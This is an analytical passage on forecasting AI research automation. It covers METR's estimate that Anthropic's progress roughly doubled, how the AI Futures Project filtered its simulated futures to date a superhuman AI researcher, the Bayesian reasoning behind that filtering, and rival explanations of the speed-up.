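That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the noise in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, and METR thought most of these fitted the data about equally well. The size of the break again depends on the scale of the index. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

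Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

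The team did not rely on the index alone, but outsiders can't evaluate the other evidence. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and point out where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

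The estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is even weaker. METR introduced it as a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the reasons for the estimate were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

### From twice as fast to 1.7

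To compare METR's findings with its own model, the AI Futures Project used the factor by which AI alone speeds up progress. Its figure of about 1.7 corresponds to 2^0.8, which credits AI with 80% of a doubling. The same calculation with other values from METR's range gives:

| Overall acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
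| 1.4-fold | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Even with the share fixed at 80%, METR's range runs from 1.2 to 2.4.

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues reported that even the most aggressive of the project's forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by that month. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment.

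### Keeping the futures that match

Each run of the AI Futures Model draws its parameters at random and produces one simulated future. In every future, AI speeds up research by some factor in November 2026. The team kept the equations and parameter ranges unchanged, discarded the futures that did not match METR's figures, and based the forecast on the rest.

They used the filtered model to date the superhuman AI researcher, or SAR. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo's median for it in August had been the end of 2028. The filtered median was February 2027, three months after the update. Beside it the team set several extrapolations that use little or none of the model:

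| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of research feedback | During 2027 |
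| Exponential growth in staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes further automation, which most of the simple methods leave out. It also starts from stronger AI. In the median surviving future, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Nobody had observed this match, but the team inferred it because a speed-up of 1.7 usually requires it in their equations.

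The date moved later when they also required futures to match their second reading, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Most futures that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May, so they had climbed more steeply than those that matched both readings. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gain above 1 grows exponentially and the milestone comes at a speed-up of 5. If the speed-up rises from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November, the gain doubles every 2.1 months and the milestone comes about 5 months after November. If it rises from 1.2 instead, the gain doubles every 3.3 months and the milestone comes about 8 months after November.

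Most of the simple extrapolations depend on Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so they are not independent checks. The team judged that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and did not adopt the February date. Their forecast is later than the filtered median and close to the results of most of the simple methods. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

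### Filtering as Bayes' rule

Filtering is an extreme use of Bayes' rule. Under that rule, a forecaster multiplies the prior weight of each possibility by the probability that possibility gives to what was observed, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model has only three settings, which imply speed-ups of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7 in November and have prior weights of 70%, 26% and 4%. The forecaster then observes a speed-up of 1.7.

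If the match must be exact, only the third setting remains, and its probability rises from 4% to 100%. But the observation has some error, so suppose that error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A true speed-up of 1.1 is two standard deviations from the observed value, which makes the observation 0.14 times as probable as it would be under the third setting. For a speed-up of 1.3, the figure is 0.41. Multiplying these relative probabilities by the prior weights gives 0.095, 0.107 and 0.040 for the three settings, which rescale to 39%, 44% and 17%.

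| Speed-up under the setting | Prior weight | Exact match | Error of 0.15 | Error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 0% | Under 1% | 39% |
| 1.3 | 26% | 0% | 16% | 44% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 100% | 84% | 17% |

The forecast date can depend heavily on the size of the error. If the three settings put the superhuman researcher in 2031, 2029 and early 2027, the median is early 2027 with an exact match or an error of 0.15, but 2029 with an error of 0.3. The larger error is not pessimistic, because METR's range for AI's own speed-up, 1.2 to 2.4, is about four times 0.3 wide, and METR would not have been surprised by either end.

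The result also depends on the prior weight of the rare setting. With a prior weight of 1% for the third setting and 29% for the second, the third would end at about 4% instead of 17%. In a model with many parameters, that weight is set indirectly by the tails of the parameter distributions, which the modelers probably thought about least. If 4% of 1,000 simulations reach the observed speed-up, the filtered forecast rests on 40 futures. More simulations would make the calculation more precise but would not make the tails more trustworthy.

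### Filtering compared with intercept correction

Suppose the unfiltered model's middle forecast for November was a speed-up of 1.2. An intercept correction would add the residual of 0.5 to its later forecasts and leave its parameters unchanged. The corrected forecast would combine a speed-up of 1.7 with a level of AI research taste that produces only 1.2 under the model's equations. Filtering avoids this contradiction because every surviving future obeys the equations. A forecaster can still ask what would happen if computing power grew more slowly, and the answer will reflect the stronger feedback.

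The drawback is that the result now depends entirely on the equations. Cotra's calculation of what a doubled pace implies for researchers is an example. Since training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to about 10-fold, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their own work had sped up about 12-fold on average. This fits Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

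The same observation implies different increases in labour under different equations. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must have risen about 6-fold if it matters as much as computing power, and almost 100-fold if its exponent is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range for METR's simpler model. Under that model, a 100-fold rise would mean that AI already does about 99% of the research tasks. A forecaster who filtered that model's simulated futures on the same observation would conclude that the milestone had already come, or that the model was wrong. Neither model's equations are certain enough for one observation to date the milestone to the month.

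When a model has the wrong structure, filtering changes its parameters to compensate for the error. Refitting did the same to the feedback coefficient of the British money equation after 1984. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for research taste, so filtering could change that parameter to fit a speed-up that had another cause. Filtering also treats a parameter as if it had always had its new value, which is appropriate if the earlier estimate was wrong but not if the parameter itself changed.

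### Other causes of the speed-up

Several critics think the source was at least partly something else. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in November 2026, points to the earlier acceleration on Epoch's public index. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while progress in Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later. Few people credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because the assistants were not yet good enough.

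The timing fits METR's view that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI now causes most of the faster pace, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that claim. If AI's share were 20% instead of 80%, its speed-up would be 1.15, within what Greenblatt had expected, and the project's August forecasts would have needed little correction.

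Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up. This input is separate from training compute, for which METR ruled out faster growth. If he is right, the speed-up would last only as long as developers kept adding chips for experiments.

The shape of the break is also uncertain. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's index and found that it is also fitted well by a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. With AI's share at 80%, that slope would imply a speed-up of about 1.5. METR's data from unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but they are compatible with a jump followed by faster growth.

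Even if the reading of 1.7 is correct, it would be more informative about timelines than about takeoff speed. Davidson (2026) makes this distinction in *Updates from METR report* using a feedback loop in which better AI adds research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. He thinks METR's result is strong evidence that better AI adds a lot of labour, so full automation of AI research should come sooner. He also thinks it rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any doubling of the pace. But a shortage could still slow later gains, so he raised his probability of accelerating progress after full automation only moderately. He adds that anyone who doubts AI supplied the extra labour should conclude that research effort yields more progress than they had thought, because the pace did rise.

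Tadepalli goes further. The project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts across white-collar work would arrive before 2028. People who expect a slower transition usually say that AI researchers will lack data from fields outside AI, and METR's assessment did not study this. Filtering can still move the later milestone earlier, because each simulated future uses one set of parameters throughout. A forecaster who shared Tadepalli's doubt could filter only the dates up to the superhuman researcher and set the time from there to superintelligence separately.

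### Down in February, up in November

The same forecasters judged AI to be running behind their scenario in February and ahead of it in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 was five months ahead of AI 2027, which means the scenario reached 1.7 around April 2027. At 65% of its original pace, the scenario would not have reached 1.7 until about May 2028. The February correction would have increased the error on this quantity from five months to about eighteen.

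Those two judgements compared different things, which explains part of the reversal. The February figure was an average over benchmark scores, company finances and computing power, while the November figure was AI's contribution to research. Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that contribution to be behind pace in February, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. A single multiplier applied the benchmarks' slow pace to the research feedback too, and that feedback sets the speed of takeoff.

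The project's own forecasts were more consistent than the grades. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August, while Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The November update was the third revision toward earlier dates. If forecasters use all their information, each revision should be as likely to go one way as the other, so this run suggests that they were adjusting too little each time. The evidence is weak because three coin tosses come up the same way one time in four. The new model of December 2025 had also made the dates years later.

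They did hold back in one part of their August reasoning. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that AI's help with coding, measured as uplift minus 1, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who felt it was growing more slowly. In the simple version of the uplift method, using 3.6 months would have moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from May 2028 to November 2027. But if staff were exaggerating more as the tools became popular, his caution was reasonable.

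Outsiders also had old information. In an August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR later calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Forecasters who rely on public data have a forecast origin some months before they publish, and part of what was surprising in November had existed inside the company since the summer.

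Most of these corrections will take years to check, but the filtered median, February 2027, is less than three months away. If that month passes without a superhuman AI researcher, that alone will not refute the filtered model, because half of its surviving futures have later dates. New readings of AI's contribution will be more useful, because that contribution rises steeply month by month in the futures that gave the February date. A figure still near 1.7 in the spring would count heavily against those futures.
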